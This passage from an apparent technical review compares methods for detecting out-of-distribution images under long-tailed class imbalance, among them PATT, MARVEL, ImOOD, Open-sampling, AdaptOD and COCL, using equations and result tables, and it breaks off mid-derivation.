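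Pushing tail images away from outliers doesn't add any tail images. He and colleagues argue that the network lacks information about how varied a rare class can be. EAT, another long-tailed method, adds variety by pasting tail images onto outlier images. He and colleagues' method, PATT (short for "Prioritizing Attention to Tail"), adds it in feature space by fitting a probability distribution to each class and training on the pairs of images that this distribution would generate.

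They use the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which resembles a bell curve for directions. After scaling every feature vector $z$ to length one, all images lie on the surface of a sphere in $d$ dimensions. The density of a class there is

$$p(z \mid \mu, \kappa) = C_d(\kappa)\,\exp\!\big(\kappa\,\mu^{\top} z\big), \qquad C_d(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa^{\nu}}{(2\pi)^{\nu+1}\, I_{\nu}(\kappa)}, \qquad \nu = \tfrac{d}{2}-1 .$$

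The unit vector $\mu$ is the mean direction of the class, and $\kappa \ge 0$ determines how tightly its images cluster around it. The constant $C_d(\kappa)$, which contains a modified Bessel function $I_{\nu}$, makes the total probability one. At $\kappa = 0$ the class is spread evenly over the sphere. At $\kappa = 10$ the density in the mean direction is about 150 times the density 60 degrees away.

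The von Mises–Fisher distribution suits rare classes for two reasons. First, feature vectors of frequent classes tend to be longer, as Anudeep and Sundaresan note, and scaling all vectors to length one removes that advantage. Second, the distribution has few parameters, only a direction and one number for the spread. A Gaussian in 512 dimensions needs a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries, too many to estimate from five images.

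Drawing many samples at every training step would be slow, so He and colleagues calculate what the contrastive loss becomes when the number of samples is infinite. The sums over images turn into averages over the class distributions. For class $j$, the average of $\exp(z^{\top}v/t)$ over directions $v$ drawn from its distribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(z^{\top} v/t)\big] = \frac{C_d(\kappa_j)}{C_d(\tilde\kappa_j)}, \qquad \tilde\kappa_j = \big\lVert \kappa_j\mu_j + z/t \big\rVert .$$

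This holds because multiplying the density by $\exp(z^{\top}v/t)$ gives another function of the same exponential form, with $\kappa_j\mu_j + z/t$ in place of $\kappa_j\mu_j$. The loss for an image of class $y$ is then

$$\mathcal{L}(z,y) = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, C_d(\kappa_y)/C_d(\tilde\kappa_y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\, C_d(\kappa_j)/C_d(\tilde\kappa_j)} ,$$

where $\pi_j$ is the class prior. The formula makes the unlimited pairs cheap: PATT trains on CIFAR10-LT in 2,078 seconds, compared with 2,140 for PASCL and 4,248 for EAT.

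The generated pairs are limited because they come from a distribution that is fitted to the same few images and spreads equally in every direction around $\mu$. If all fifty trucks in the training set are photographed from the side, PATT generates variation around side views and has no information about how a truck looks from the front.

### PATT's temperature and feature calibration

PATT trains its classifier with logit adjustment and divides the logits by a temperature $\varepsilon = 0.7$, which makes the probabilities more extreme. He et al. include the temperature to raise confidence on known images and so widen the gap to outliers. Its value seems to matter little near 0.7. On CIFAR100-LT, AUROC was 76.25% at 0.7 and 76.09% at 0.9, though it fell to 72.78% at 0.3. The full loss also includes outlier exposure, with a weight of 0.1 for the CIFAR sets.

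After training, PATT rescales the features. For each feature $k$, He and colleagues multiply its value $z_k$ by the gradient of a class's logit with respect to $z_k$, using the true class for known images and the predicted class for outliers. With a linear final layer, this product is the feature's contribution to the logit. They sum these contributions over a class-balanced set of known images, subtract those for auxiliary outliers, and divide by the class prior so that rare classes count more. They then rescale the results to lie between 0 and 2 and use them as weights on the features of every test image. This amplifies features that matter for tail classes and shrinks those that make outliers look familiar. The OOD score is the energy score of the rescaled features.

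PATT detects outliers better than PASCL on all three benchmarks. Its false rejection rate is 29.89 ± 1.4% on CIFAR10-LT, with 84.77% accuracy, 62.94 ± 1.4% on CIFAR100-LT, with 50.07% accuracy, and 80.57% on ImageNet-LT, with 55.14% accuracy. He and colleagues also added the components one at a time. Each cell in the table gives the false rejection rate, then tail accuracy.

| Components | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
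|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary contrastive loss) | 58.09 / 63.00 | 72.22 / 10.97 | 88.76 / 9.24 |
| Generated pairs | 49.09 / 66.47 | 64.91 / 17.00 | 83.39 / 13.79 |
| Logit adjustment with temperature | 48.18 / 70.77 | 69.80 / 27.12 | 82.08 / 31.58 |
| Generated pairs and logit adjustment | 32.35 / 70.00 | 64.25 / 27.12 | 81.92 / 33.17 |
| All, with feature calibration | 29.89 / 79.67 | 62.94 / 31.03 | 80.57 / 34.19 |

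PATT's generated pairs address scarcity. Used alone on ImageNet-LT, they raise tail accuracy by 4.6 points, while logit adjustment raises it by 22.3. Logit adjustment also raises it more on CIFAR10-LT and CIFAR100-LT, so most of PATT's gain in tail accuracy comes from correcting for class frequencies. Neither component is consistently better for detection. Used alone, logit adjustment lowers the false rejection rate slightly more on CIFAR10-LT (9.9 points against 9.0) and ImageNet-LT (6.7 against 5.4), while the generated pairs lower it more on CIFAR100-LT (7.3 against 2.4). The gains from generated pairs don't isolate the effect of scarcity, because their loss also contains the class priors.

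PATT's lead over PASCL has other sources too. In the comparison by He and colleagues, most of the PASCL figures come from the original paper, but PATT was trained with different image augmentation. Without any of PATT's three components, their setup already reached 78.10% accuracy on CIFAR10-LT, slightly above PASCL's 77.08%. On ImageNet-LT, PATT's accuracy gain over PASCL is all in the head classes, where it reaches 69.72% against 54.73%. Its tail accuracy of 34.19% is 2 points below PASCL's.

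### MARVEL: several experts for medical images

Anudeep and Sundaresan applied von Mises–Fisher models to medical images in July 2026. Their system, MARVEL, starts from a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet, and four small classifiers, or experts, share its features. Three of them assign classes. Their logit for class $c$ is

$$\ell_c(z) = \log \frac{C_d(\kappa_c)}{C_d\big(\lVert \kappa_c\mu_c + z\rVert\big)} ,$$

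which is the logarithm of the ratio in PATT's loss with $t = 1$. When $\kappa_c$ is very large, the logit approaches the cosine of the angle between the image and the class direction. At smaller values the boundaries between classes can curve, which allows for classes with different spreads.

The three class experts use logit adjustment in their losses to correct for class frequencies, each with a different strength. The expert with strength 0 favours head classes, the one with strength 1 favours neither group, and the one with strength 2 favours tail classes. MARVEL averages their probabilities to choose a label. Each of these experts also has an extra output for outliers. The fourth expert only separates known images from outliers, and the OOD score averages its outlier probability with the mean outlier probability of the other three.

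Anudeep and Sundaresan trained MARVEL on retinal photographs (RFMiD), skin lesions (ISIC2019) and colorectal tissue (NCTCRC), all with an imbalance ratio of 50. They tested it on five kinds of outliers: diseases or tissues withheld from training, corrupted images, two sets from related medical sources, and everyday photographs.

| | RFMiD | ISIC2019 | NCTCRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in rarest class | 4 | 72 | 170 |
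| Accuracy averaged over classes | 50.52 | 67.18 | 89.38 |
| False acceptance rate, mean of five kinds | 21.11 | 32.85 | 36.49 |
| False acceptance rate, withheld classes | 91.15 | 94.68 | 83.93 |
| AUROC, withheld classes | 59.85 | 54.04 | 69.18 |

MARVEL has the lowest mean false acceptance rate of the six methods tested on each dataset. The largest reduction given in the paper's abstract, 36.9 points on NCTCRC, is relative to EAT, which ranked second by AUROC. COCL accepted far fewer outliers than EAT on that dataset, and MARVEL's rate is 15.6 points lower than COCL's.

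MARVEL has a serious weakness on withheld classes that is not visible in the means. It accepts no everyday photographs, but it was trained with everyday photographs as outliers. When the outliers come from withheld classes, it accepts 84% to 95% of them, and its AUROC on skin lesions is close to chance. Those outliers represent patients with an unknown disease, whom a clinic most needs the system to refer.

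All three datasets have the same imbalance ratio but very different numbers of images, so comparing them is a rough test of the scarcity explanation. Classification improves as the rarest class grows from 4 to 170 images. But RFMiD has 16 known classes while the other two have six each, and Anudeep and Sundaresan attribute part of its difficulty to subtle differences between retinal diseases. Average detection is worst on NCTCRC, which has the most images, though the outliers differ between datasets too.

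Their reruns of older methods are more directly relevant to the argument. PATT classified images much more accurately than PASCL on all three datasets. On NCTCRC, its average accuracy across classes was 84.36%, against 64.43% for PASCL. But PATT was worse on average at detecting outliers on all three, and on NCTCRC it accepted 98% of them, against 54% for PASCL. If tail images look like outliers because the model has learned the rare classes poorly, better classification should have improved detection. The comparison is limited because Anudeep and Sundaresan ran a competing method on data its designers had not tuned it for.

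### Outliers that receive head-class labels

Scarcity can explain why detectors flag rare known images as outliers. But Liu and colleagues found that most of the outliers that detectors accept receive head-class labels, which scarcity does not explain by itself. The network was trained on thousands of airplane images, so a lack of examples cannot be why it mistakes an outlier for an airplane.

A defender of the scarcity view could reply that a class with few images occupies only a small region of feature space and the head classes occupy most of the rest, so an outlier almost anywhere would get a head-class label. The plot in which ships take up less space than automobiles fits this explanation. But the explanation depends on some classes having more images than others. If every class had fifty, none would have a larger region for outliers to fall in.

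PASCL does not address this error directly, because its contrastive loss never compares outliers with head images. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* accepts that models flag tail images because such images are scarce, but it attributes the labelling of outliers as head classes to the abundance of head images. It therefore adds a loss with outliers as anchors and head images as negatives. That loss also pulls outliers towards a single learned vector, which Wang and colleagues had advised against.

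Training on a small balanced set, with fifty images in each CIFAR-10 class, would help separate the effect of scarcity from that of imbalance. If scarcity is enough to make a class look like outliers, airplanes should overlap with outliers as much as trucks do in CIFAR10-LT, and the model should no longer favour the classes that were large in CIFAR10-LT when it assigns accepted outliers to classes. Neither Wang and colleagues nor He and colleagues ran this experiment.

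## The view that class frequencies bias the detector at both ends

Another explanation is that detection degrades because of the training classes' relative sizes, not their absolute sizes. If every class in CIFAR10-LT had a thousand times as many images, airplanes would still outnumber trucks by 100 to 1. On this view, a detector would still flag trucks as outliers and mistake some outliers for airplanes.

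### An ideal detector with skewed class priors

Imagine a detector with perfect information: the exact probability density of images in each class, $p(x \mid c)$, and of outliers, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. It can score an image by the ratio of the two, weighting each class by its prior $\pi_c$:

$$r(x) = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c\, p(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

A high $r(x)$ means the image is probably known. If known images and outliers are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best rule is to accept an image when $r(x)$ exceeds 1.

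For example, one image is a truck whose density is 20 times higher under the truck class than under the outliers. Another is an outlier whose density is 3 times higher under the airplane class than under the outliers. Both have negligible density under the other nine classes. The densities are made up for illustration, but the class priors, 0.4% for trucks and 40% for airplanes, are those of CIFAR10-LT.

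| Image | Score with equal priors | Score with CIFAR10-LT priors |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Outlier resembling an airplane | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The detector gets both images right with equal priors, but with the training priors it flags the truck and accepts the outlier. The densities are exact, so neither error comes from a lack of examples. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors, because the outlier now scores 15 times as high as the truck.

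An image that resembles only class $c$ passes the threshold if its density under that class is more than $1/\pi_c$ times its density under the outliers. With equal priors, this factor is 10 for every class. With the training priors, it is 248 for trucks and 2.5 for airplanes. Only airplanes, automobiles and birds each make up more than a tenth of CIFAR10-LT, so the skew makes it easier for an image to pass as one of those three and harder to pass as one of the other seven.

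The training priors are correct if trucks are as rare in deployment as in training, but they cause avoidable errors on the benchmarks because the test sets are balanced.

Some real detectors approximate this ideal. For example, a network that learns to separate equal numbers of known images and outliers estimates $r/(1+r)$. Other scores, such as MSP, are less closely related to the density ratio. The example therefore proves that skewed frequencies can produce both errors, but measuring how much of the decline they cause requires experiments.

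Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution Data through In-distribution Class Prior*, drew a balanced and an imbalanced training set from ImageNet with the same total number of images, a control that the CIFAR comparison lacked. They then tested MSP, ODIN, the energy score and GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of a gradient. All four detected outliers much worse after imbalanced training. The total amount of data cannot explain that drop, but the shortage of tail images still could, because the tail classes had fewer images than the same classes in the balanced set.

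### The exact correction

If the class densities stay the same and only the priors change, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let $q_c(x)$ be the probability of class $c$ for an image that is known to be ID, under the training priors. The score for a balanced test set is then

$$r_{\text{bal}}(x) = b(x)\, r(x), \qquad b(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{q_c(x)}{\pi_c} .$$

With equal numbers of known images and outliers, $r(x)$ is the odds that the image is known. The correction multiplies those odds by $b(x)$, the average over classes of posterior divided by prior. For the truck, $b(x)$ is 24.8, which raises the score from 0.08 back to 2.0. For the outlier, it is 0.25, which lowers the score from 1.2 back to 0.3. The correction also divides the score of every real airplane by four, so it can improve detection of trucks while making detection of airplanes somewhat worse.

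The correction works badly with outlier exposure, for the same reason that logit adjustment does. For an outlier with a flat output, $b(x)$ is about 6.2, and for a clear airplane photograph it is 0.25, so the correction raises the outlier's score 25-fold relative to the airplane's. If the class priors were the training target for outliers, $b(x)$ would be exactly 1.

### The theorem behind ImOOD

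Liu and colleagues followed their count of errors by class with a theorem and a training method, which they call ImOOD. They write $P(i \mid x)$ for the probability that image $x$ is ID and relate its values under balanced and imbalanced data by

$$P^{\text{bal}}(i \mid x) = \beta(x)\, P(i \mid x), \qquad \beta(x) = \sum_{y=1}^{K} \gamma_y(x)\,\frac{P(y \mid x, i)}{\pi_y} .$$

The factor $\gamma_y(x) = \frac{1}{K}\,P^{\text{bal}}(x \mid y)/P(x \mid y)$ allows the class densities to differ between the two settings. After balanced training, $\beta(x)$ is 1 for every image. After long-tailed training, it tends to be large for images that look like tail classes and small for images that look like head classes. An uncorrected detector therefore underestimates the probability that real trucks are in-distribution and overestimates it for outliers that resemble airplanes.

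The theorem is correct about the direction of both errors, but its formula differs from the exact correction. If the class densities are unchanged, $\gamma_y(x)$ is $1/K$ and $\beta(x)$ equals $b(x)$. Liu and colleagues then multiply the probability by this factor, whereas the exact correction multiplies the odds. In the truck example, the detector's probability that the image is known is 0.075. Multiplying it by 24.8 gives 1.85, which is too large to be a probability. Multiplying the odds by 24.8 gives a probability of 0.67.

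The discrepancy comes from the proof's assumption that the overall density of images $P(x)$ is the same under balanced and imbalanced priors. But if trucks become more common, so do images that look like trucks. In the example, the overall density at the truck image rises by a factor of 2.8, and dividing 1.85 by 2.8 gives the correct 0.67.

This affects how images rank as well as the size of the numbers. Consider an airplane that the detector rates 99.9% likely to be known, and an outlier that faintly resembles a truck and is rated 2% likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.25 for the airplane and 0.50 for the outlier, so the outlier ranks higher. Multiplying the odds gives 248 for the airplane and 0.5 for the outlier, so the airplane ranks higher.

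### ImOOD's training loss and results

Liu and colleagues prevent impossible probabilities by learning $\gamma_y(x)$ with an extra layer of the network and adding a penalty, $\max\{0,\ \beta(x)\,\sigma(g(x)) - 1\}$. Here $g(x)$ is the detector's logit for "known" and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns it into a probability. The detector itself learns from a binary cross-entropy loss on a shifted logit:

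$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(g(x) - \Delta(x),\, t\big), \qquad \Delta(x) = \log\!\big[(\beta(x)-1)\,e^{g(x)} + \beta(x)\big],$$

where $t$ is 1 for known images and 0 for outliers. For a truck, $\Delta(x)$ is positive, so the network has to produce a larger logit to reach the same loss. For an outlier that looks like an airplane, $\Delta(x)$ is negative and the network has to produce a smaller one. Liu and colleagues set $\Delta(x)$ to zero wherever it would push the other way. At test time the detector uses $g(x)$ alone, so the method adds no cost.

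The same derivation with odds gives $\Delta(x) = \log b(x)$, which needs no penalty. This shift is also defined for every image, whereas the published one is undefined when $\beta(x) < \sigma(g(x))$. Liu and colleagues do not report testing the simpler version.

They did test how much the learned factor contributes. The table gives results on CIFAR10-LT for a detector with one extra output that separates known images from outliers. It treats the FPR95 figures as false rejection rates. Liu and colleagues define FPR95 as the false acceptance rate, but their rerun of outlier exposure gave 34.06%, close to the false rejection rate of 34.65% that Wang and colleagues measured.

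| Factor $\gamma$ | AUROC | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.06 | 33.39 | 78.22 |
| Constant, $1/K$ | 89.75 | 32.67 | 78.50 |
| Learned for each class | 92.04 | 31.24 | 79.16 |
| Learned for each class and image | 92.23 | 29.95 | 79.56 |

Correcting with the class priors alone slightly lowers AUROC, and all of the gain comes from also learning $\gamma$. The learned values are higher for head classes than for tail classes, so they partly cancel the division by the prior. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model overestimating the density of tail classes because it was trained on only a narrow sample of them. $\gamma$ might also compensate for a correction that is too strong because the correction multiplies probabilities. Training the classifier with logit adjustment, as they do, may be another reason. If the probabilities in $\beta(x)$ come from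 the classifier's raw logits, they already correct for class frequency, and dividing by the prior corrects for it again.

Adding ImOOD to PASCL raises AUROC from 90.99% to 92.93% on CIFAR10-LT, from 73.32% to 74.23% on CIFAR100-LT and from 68.00% to 74.69% on ImageNet-LT. Adding it to COCL raises AUROC by only 0.3 points on each CIFAR set and 2 points on ImageNet-LT. The gain over PASCL on CIFAR10-LT shrinks to 0.4 points when the imbalance ratio is 50, as expected if the method corrects for skew. Liu and colleagues counted errors again after training with ImOOD and found them more evenly spread, but still concentrated in the same classes. They attribute the remaining concentration to the scarcity of tail images.

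### Class priors in the score of a trained model

Jiang and colleagues leave the network as it is and change only the score. They start from the assumption that outlier images are statistically independent of the known class labels, from which it follows that

$$P(Y_{\text{in}} = c \mid X_{\text{out}} = x) = \pi_c .$$

If an image carries no information about which known class it belongs to, the best estimate of each class's probability is how common that class is. A classifier trained on imbalanced data should therefore output these class priors for an outlier. Scores such as MSP and GradNorm treat a uniform output as the sign of an outlier, but a uniform output matches the priors only when the training classes are balanced.

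The assumption suits outliers that resemble no particular class. A photograph of open sky is not independent of the airplane class in this sense, and even an ideal classifier would label it an airplane with high probability. The theorem also does not guarantee that a network will output the priors for images unlike any in its training data.

Jiang and colleagues modify existing scores in two ways. Their scores are higher for known images, the reverse of an OOD score. For scores that refer to the uniform distribution, they replace it with the vector of class priors $\pi$:

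$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\big(p_c(x) - \pi_c\big), \qquad S_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\Vert\, p(x)\big)}{\partial w} \right\rVert_1 .$$

With the CIFAR10-LT priors, a 50% probability for airplane contributes 0.10 to the first score and a 30% probability for truck contributes 0.30. The second score measures how strongly the weights $w$ would have to change to make the output match the priors. Other scores, such as ODIN and energy, are multiplied by $1 - \cos(p(x), \pi)$, which is small when the output points in the same direction as the priors.

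They tested both changes on a ResNet101 trained on the most skewed of seven subsets of ImageNet, without auxiliary outliers. The figures are averages over four outlier sets: iNaturalist (species photographs), SUN and Places (scenes), and a set of textures.

| Score | Change | AUROC | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | replace | 60.03 → 60.71 | 95.44 → 94.48 |
| GradNorm | replace | 71.26 → 76.05 | 80.45 → 70.12 |
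| ODIN | reweight | 60.69 → 77.73 | 95.52 → 72.72 |
| Energy | reweight | 59.93 → 73.02 | 95.30 → 78.75 |

MSP barely changes, probably because each prior is tiny when there are 1,000 classes. GradNorm's AUROC gain grows from 1.3 points on the least skewed subset to 4.8 on the most skewed.

The large gains from reweighting are less certain. The cosine term reaches an AUROC of 77.65% when used alone as a score, so ODIN contributes almost nothing to the reweighted result. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on ten training sets that differed in which classes were rare. The cosine score averaged only about 65%, compared with 72% for unmodified GradNorm and 75% for GradNorm with class priors. The cosine score's success on the first dataset therefore seems to depend on which ImageNet classes happened to be common. Jiang and colleagues did not test reweighted ODIN on the ten sets.

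They also split the GradNorm results by class size, counting classes with more than 100 training images as head and those with fewer than 20 as tail.

| Outliers | AUROC, head | AUROC, tail |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.68 → 87.56 | 82.51 → 93.38 |
| SUN | 73.13 → 68.13 | 75.13 → 81.82 |
| Places | 68.86 → 61.71 | 71.64 → 78.51 |
| Textures | 51.61 → 52.56 | 58.62 → 69.40 |

Jiang and colleagues raised tail AUROC by 7 to 11 points without adding tail images or changing any weights. This is the best evidence that scarcity is not the whole explanation, because the network must already have contained information separating tail images from outliers that the original score did not use.

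However, head AUROC falls by 5 points on SUN and 7 on Places. This is expected, because the correction lowers the scores of all head-like images, including those that really belong to head classes. Unusually, GradNorm's AUROC before the correction was about as high for the tail as for the head, or higher, whereas outlier exposure leaves a wide gap between them on CIFAR10-LT.

Liu and colleagues ran ImOOD on the same benchmark with a smaller network, MobileNet, using synthetic outliers instead of real ones. ImOOD's AUROC averaged 79.5%, against 76.6% for reweighted ODIN. ImOOD requires training, whereas Jiang and colleagues' methods work on a model that is already trained.

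### Stronger penalties for outliers that resemble common classes

Class frequencies can also enter through the loss on auxiliary outliers. Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, start from a trained classifier and count how many of 300,000 auxiliary outliers it assigns to each class. Dividing these counts $N_c$ by their total gives an estimated class distribution for outliers. They raise each share to a power $a$ and rescale the results to sum to one, which gives weights $\nu_c$. Each outlier then gets a value

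$$Z(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c(x)\,\nu_c ,$$

which is high when the classifier assigns it to a class that attracts many outliers.

Their method builds on EnergyOE, which fine-tunes the classifier so that known images have an energy below one limit and outliers have an energy above another, $m_{\text{out}}$. Choi and colleagues make the second requirement stricter as $Z(x)$ grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{aux}}\Big[ Z(x)\,\max\big(0,\; m_{\text{out}} + \alpha Z(x) - E(x)\big)^2 \Big].$$

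$E(x)$ is the energy score. (The published equation subtracts in the opposite order, which would lower the energy of outliers and contradicts the paper's description of the loss.) Choi and colleagues use $m_{\text{out}} = -5$ and $\alpha = 10$ for CIFAR10-LT. If $a = 1$, and 30% of outliers get the label airplane and 3% the label truck, the loss pushes an outlier that looks like an airplane towards an energy of at least −2, with a weight of 0.3. It pushes one that looks like a truck towards at least −4.7, with a weight of 0.03.

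The power $a$ makes it possible to test whether the direction of the weighting matters. The table gives means over six runs on CIFAR10-LT.

| Power $a$ | AUROC | False rejection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (EnergyOE) | 91.92 | 33.79 | 74.53 |
| 0.25 | 92.16 | 31.83 | 75.23 |
| 0.75 | 92.56 | 30.60 | 76.22 |
| 1.25 | 92.33 | 32.60 | 72.38 |
| −0.75 (inverted) | 90.75 | 39.82 | 64.24 |

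Penalising outliers in common classes more heavily helps, up to a point, while penalising them less heavily does considerable harm. The method improves the false rejection rate by 3.2 points on CIFAR10-LT but by only 0.3 on the full balanced CIFAR-10 set. This pattern fits the view that class frequencies bias the detector. However, fine-tuning a trained model brings a bigger gain than the weighting. EnergyOE reaches 40.88% when trained from scratch and 33.79% when fine-tuned, before Choi and colleagues add any weights.

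### Open-sampling: giving outliers the labels of rare classes

*Open-Sampling* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2022) uses outliers to balance the training set. It assigns each auxiliary outlier a random class label, drawn mostly from the rare classes, and redraws the labels in every epoch.

The idea rests on a theorem that adding outliers with uniformly random labels to the training data does not change the ideal classifier. The added images raise the joint density of image and label by the same amount for every class, so the most probable class for each image stays the same. However, uniform labels do little to balance the classes. Putting all the outliers in one rare class would change the classifier, and when Wei and colleagues tried this on long-tailed CIFAR-10, test accuracy fell.

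Their compromise draws class $c$ with probability

$$\Gamma_c = \frac{\alpha - \pi_c}{K\alpha - 1}, \qquad \alpha \ge \max_c \pi_c ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a new constant, unrelated to the one in the energy loss. At its smallest permitted value, the scheme needs the fewest outliers to equalise the classes. For CIFAR10-LT that is 37,594 outliers, enough to bring every class up to 5,000 images. Airplanes get none of them and trucks get 13%. As $\alpha$ grows, the labels approach a uniform distribution. The loss on outliers is an ordinary cross-entropy with the random label, weighted by $K\Gamma_c$ so that rare classes count more.

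Open-sampling raises accuracy on long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance ratio of 100 from 71.61% to 77.62%. Balanced Softmax, a training loss that corrects for class frequencies, reaches 78.03% without outliers, and adding Open-sampling raises this to 79.05%. For detection on CIFAR10-LT, Choi and colleagues list an AUROC of 90.24% for Open-sampling and Liu and colleagues list 91.94%, compared with 89.77% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR100-LT, both list about 74.4% for Open-sampling, compared with 72.91% for outlier exposure.

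Open-sampling seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who argue that the output for an outlier should give airplane 40% and truck 0.4%. With random labels and the weights above, the loss is lowest when the output is proportional to $\Gamma_c^2$. At the smallest $\alpha$, this gives truck about 15% and airplane zero. But a top probability of 15% is low, so the MSP score can separate such an outlier from a confidently classified image, much as it does with a uniform target.

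The method's loss also resembles Choi and colleagues' in penalising outliers most when the classifier assigns them to common classes. Choi and colleagues' inverted weighting is harmful because it barely penalises those outliers.

### The unknown class distribution of real outliers

Miao and colleagues object that nobody knows how real outliers will be distributed over the known classes, and that an estimate based on class sizes can strengthen the bias towards head classes. They give outliers their own class, so they need no estimate. Their experiments compare this approach with outlier exposure that uses a uniform target, and so don't test whether a target based on class sizes makes the bias worse.

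How strongly the objection applies depends on which distribution a method uses. The exact correction $b(x)$ uses only the training frequencies of the known classes, which can be counted directly. It also assumes that the known classes will be equally common in use, which is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues assume that outliers follow the training frequencies, and Choi and colleagues estimate their distribution from auxiliary images, so the objection applies to both methods.

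Choi and colleagues' results may include such a mismatch. On CIFAR100-LT, their weighting lowers the false rejection rate for five of the six outlier sets. For the sixth, object photographs from CIFAR-10, the rate rises from 82.60% to 85.16% and AUROC falls from 61.15% to 59.40%. They do not report which classes these images resemble, so the images could also just be hard to detect with any weighting.

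Miao, Zheng and colleagues designed AdaptOD to correct the estimate while the detector is in use. They plotted the average of $e^{f_c(x)}$ for each class over each of the six outlier sets, using a model trained on CIFAR100-LT, and the averages differed markedly between sets. An estimate from one source of outliers may therefore be wrong for another.

AdaptOD starts with a vector $P$ that holds these averages for the auxiliary outliers. For each test image it computes $G(x) = \sum_c e^{f_c(x)}$, which is high for images that look known. It treats the image as an outlier if $G(x)$ is more than three standard deviations below the mean for known training images, and then updates the average:

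$$P \leftarrow \frac{M P + e^{f(x)}}{M+1},$$

where $M$ is the number of images treated as outliers so far. The final score reduces the contribution of classes that outliers tend to resemble:

$$G^{P}(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{1 + P_c} .$$

If $P_c$ is 9 for airplane and 0 for truck, evidence for airplane counts a tenth as much as evidence for truck. The update needs no retraining and stores only the vector and the count.

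A poor starting model could make the errors worse. If AdaptOD mistakes trucks for outliers, those trucks raise the truck entry of $P$ and lower the scores of later trucks. Miao, Zheng and colleagues therefore add a training loss that evens out the energy between classes. For each class, they divide $e^{f_c(x)}$ by its sum over all known images and outliers in the training batch, so a class with many images no longer has a larger total than a class with few. The loss uses these normalised values to balance the totals across classes and across images, which also removes the need to choose energy limits by hand.

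Miao, Zheng and colleagues report that the running average performs nearly as well as a version that uses the true labels of the test images to decide which are outliers.

The filter nevertheless leaves out the outliers that matter most for the head-class error. An outlier that the model confidently classifies as an airplane has a high $G(x)$, so the filter excludes it from the average. AdaptOD can correct for such images only if the outliers it does catch lean towards the same classes. Because $G(x)$ is always positive, the filter catches nothing unless the standard deviation is less than a third of the mean.

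Unlike the other methods here, AdaptOD also learns from test images, and it needs enough similar outliers to form a useful average. A clinic that sees a few patients a year with unknown skin diseases, all different, would gain little from the updates.

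## The view that outliers need a class of their own

Miao and colleagues distrust any estimate of how outliers spread over the known classes, and they also object to the uniform target of outlier exposure. A classifier trained on skewed data favours the common classes, so a uniform target conflicts with what it learns from the known images. Their 2024 method, COCL, gives the network one extra output for outliers and sets no target over the known classes.

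### The outlier-class loss

The outlier class takes the number $K+1$, and the softmax runs over $K+1$ logits instead of $K$. The classification term is the same as in outlier exposure. The outlier term no longer pushes every known class towards a probability of $1/K$ but pushes the outlier class towards 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OCL}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\big[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\big].$$

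Miao and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.05$ and use $p_{K+1}(x)$ as the OOD score.

The outlier-class loss and outlier exposure change an outlier's logits differently. For outlier exposure, the derivative of the outlier term with respect to the logit $f_c$ is $p_c - 1/K$. For the outlier-class loss, it is $p_c$ for each known class and $p_{K+1} - 1$ for the outlier class. Training moves each logit against its derivative. Suppose a model with ten classes gives an outlier a 73% probability of being an airplane and 3% for each other class. Outlier exposure lowers the airplane logit but raises the truck logit, because 3% is below the 10% target, so the network learns to detect some evidence of a truck where there is none. The outlier-class loss lowers the logits of all the known classes, the airplane logit most, and sets no target for their relative sizes.

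Miao and colleagues compared the two losses before adding anything else:

| Training data | Outlier training | AUROC | False acceptance rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier exposure | 89.76 | 53.19 | 73.59 |
| CIFAR10-LT | Outlier class | 89.91 | 41.13 | 74.48 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier exposure | 73.52 | 86.30 | 39.42 |
| CIFAR100-LT | Outlier class | 73.56 | 81.93 | 41.54 |
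| ImageNet-LT | Outlier exposure | 68.33 | 90.98 | 44.00 |
| ImageNet-LT | Outlier class | 68.67 | 77.46 | 44.77 |

The false acceptance rate falls by 4 to 14 points, but AUROC barely changes. The outlier class must therefore do worse elsewhere on the ROC curve, and its advantage in this comparison depends on the threshold. *Refined Separate Class Learning* reports a modest gain at the other end of the curve, where the false rejection rate on CIFAR100-LT is 64.90% with a plain outlier class and 68.54% with outlier exposure.

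EnergyOE has no outlier class, and it also sets no target, uniform or otherwise, for how an outlier's probability should spread over the known classes. In the tables by Miao and colleagues, its AUROC is higher than that of the plain outlier class on all three benchmarks, by 2.0 points on CIFAR10-LT, 2.8 on CIFAR100-LT and 0.8 on ImageNet-LT. The CIFAR10-LT figure matches the one Choi and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning a trained network, so fine-tuning may explain part of that lead.

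### Class frequencies and the extra output

An outlier class removes the need to guess which known classes outliers resemble, but it doesn't remove the effect of class frequencies. A network that minimised the outlier-class loss perfectly would output

$$p_{K+1}(x) = \frac{\gamma}{r(x) + \gamma},$$

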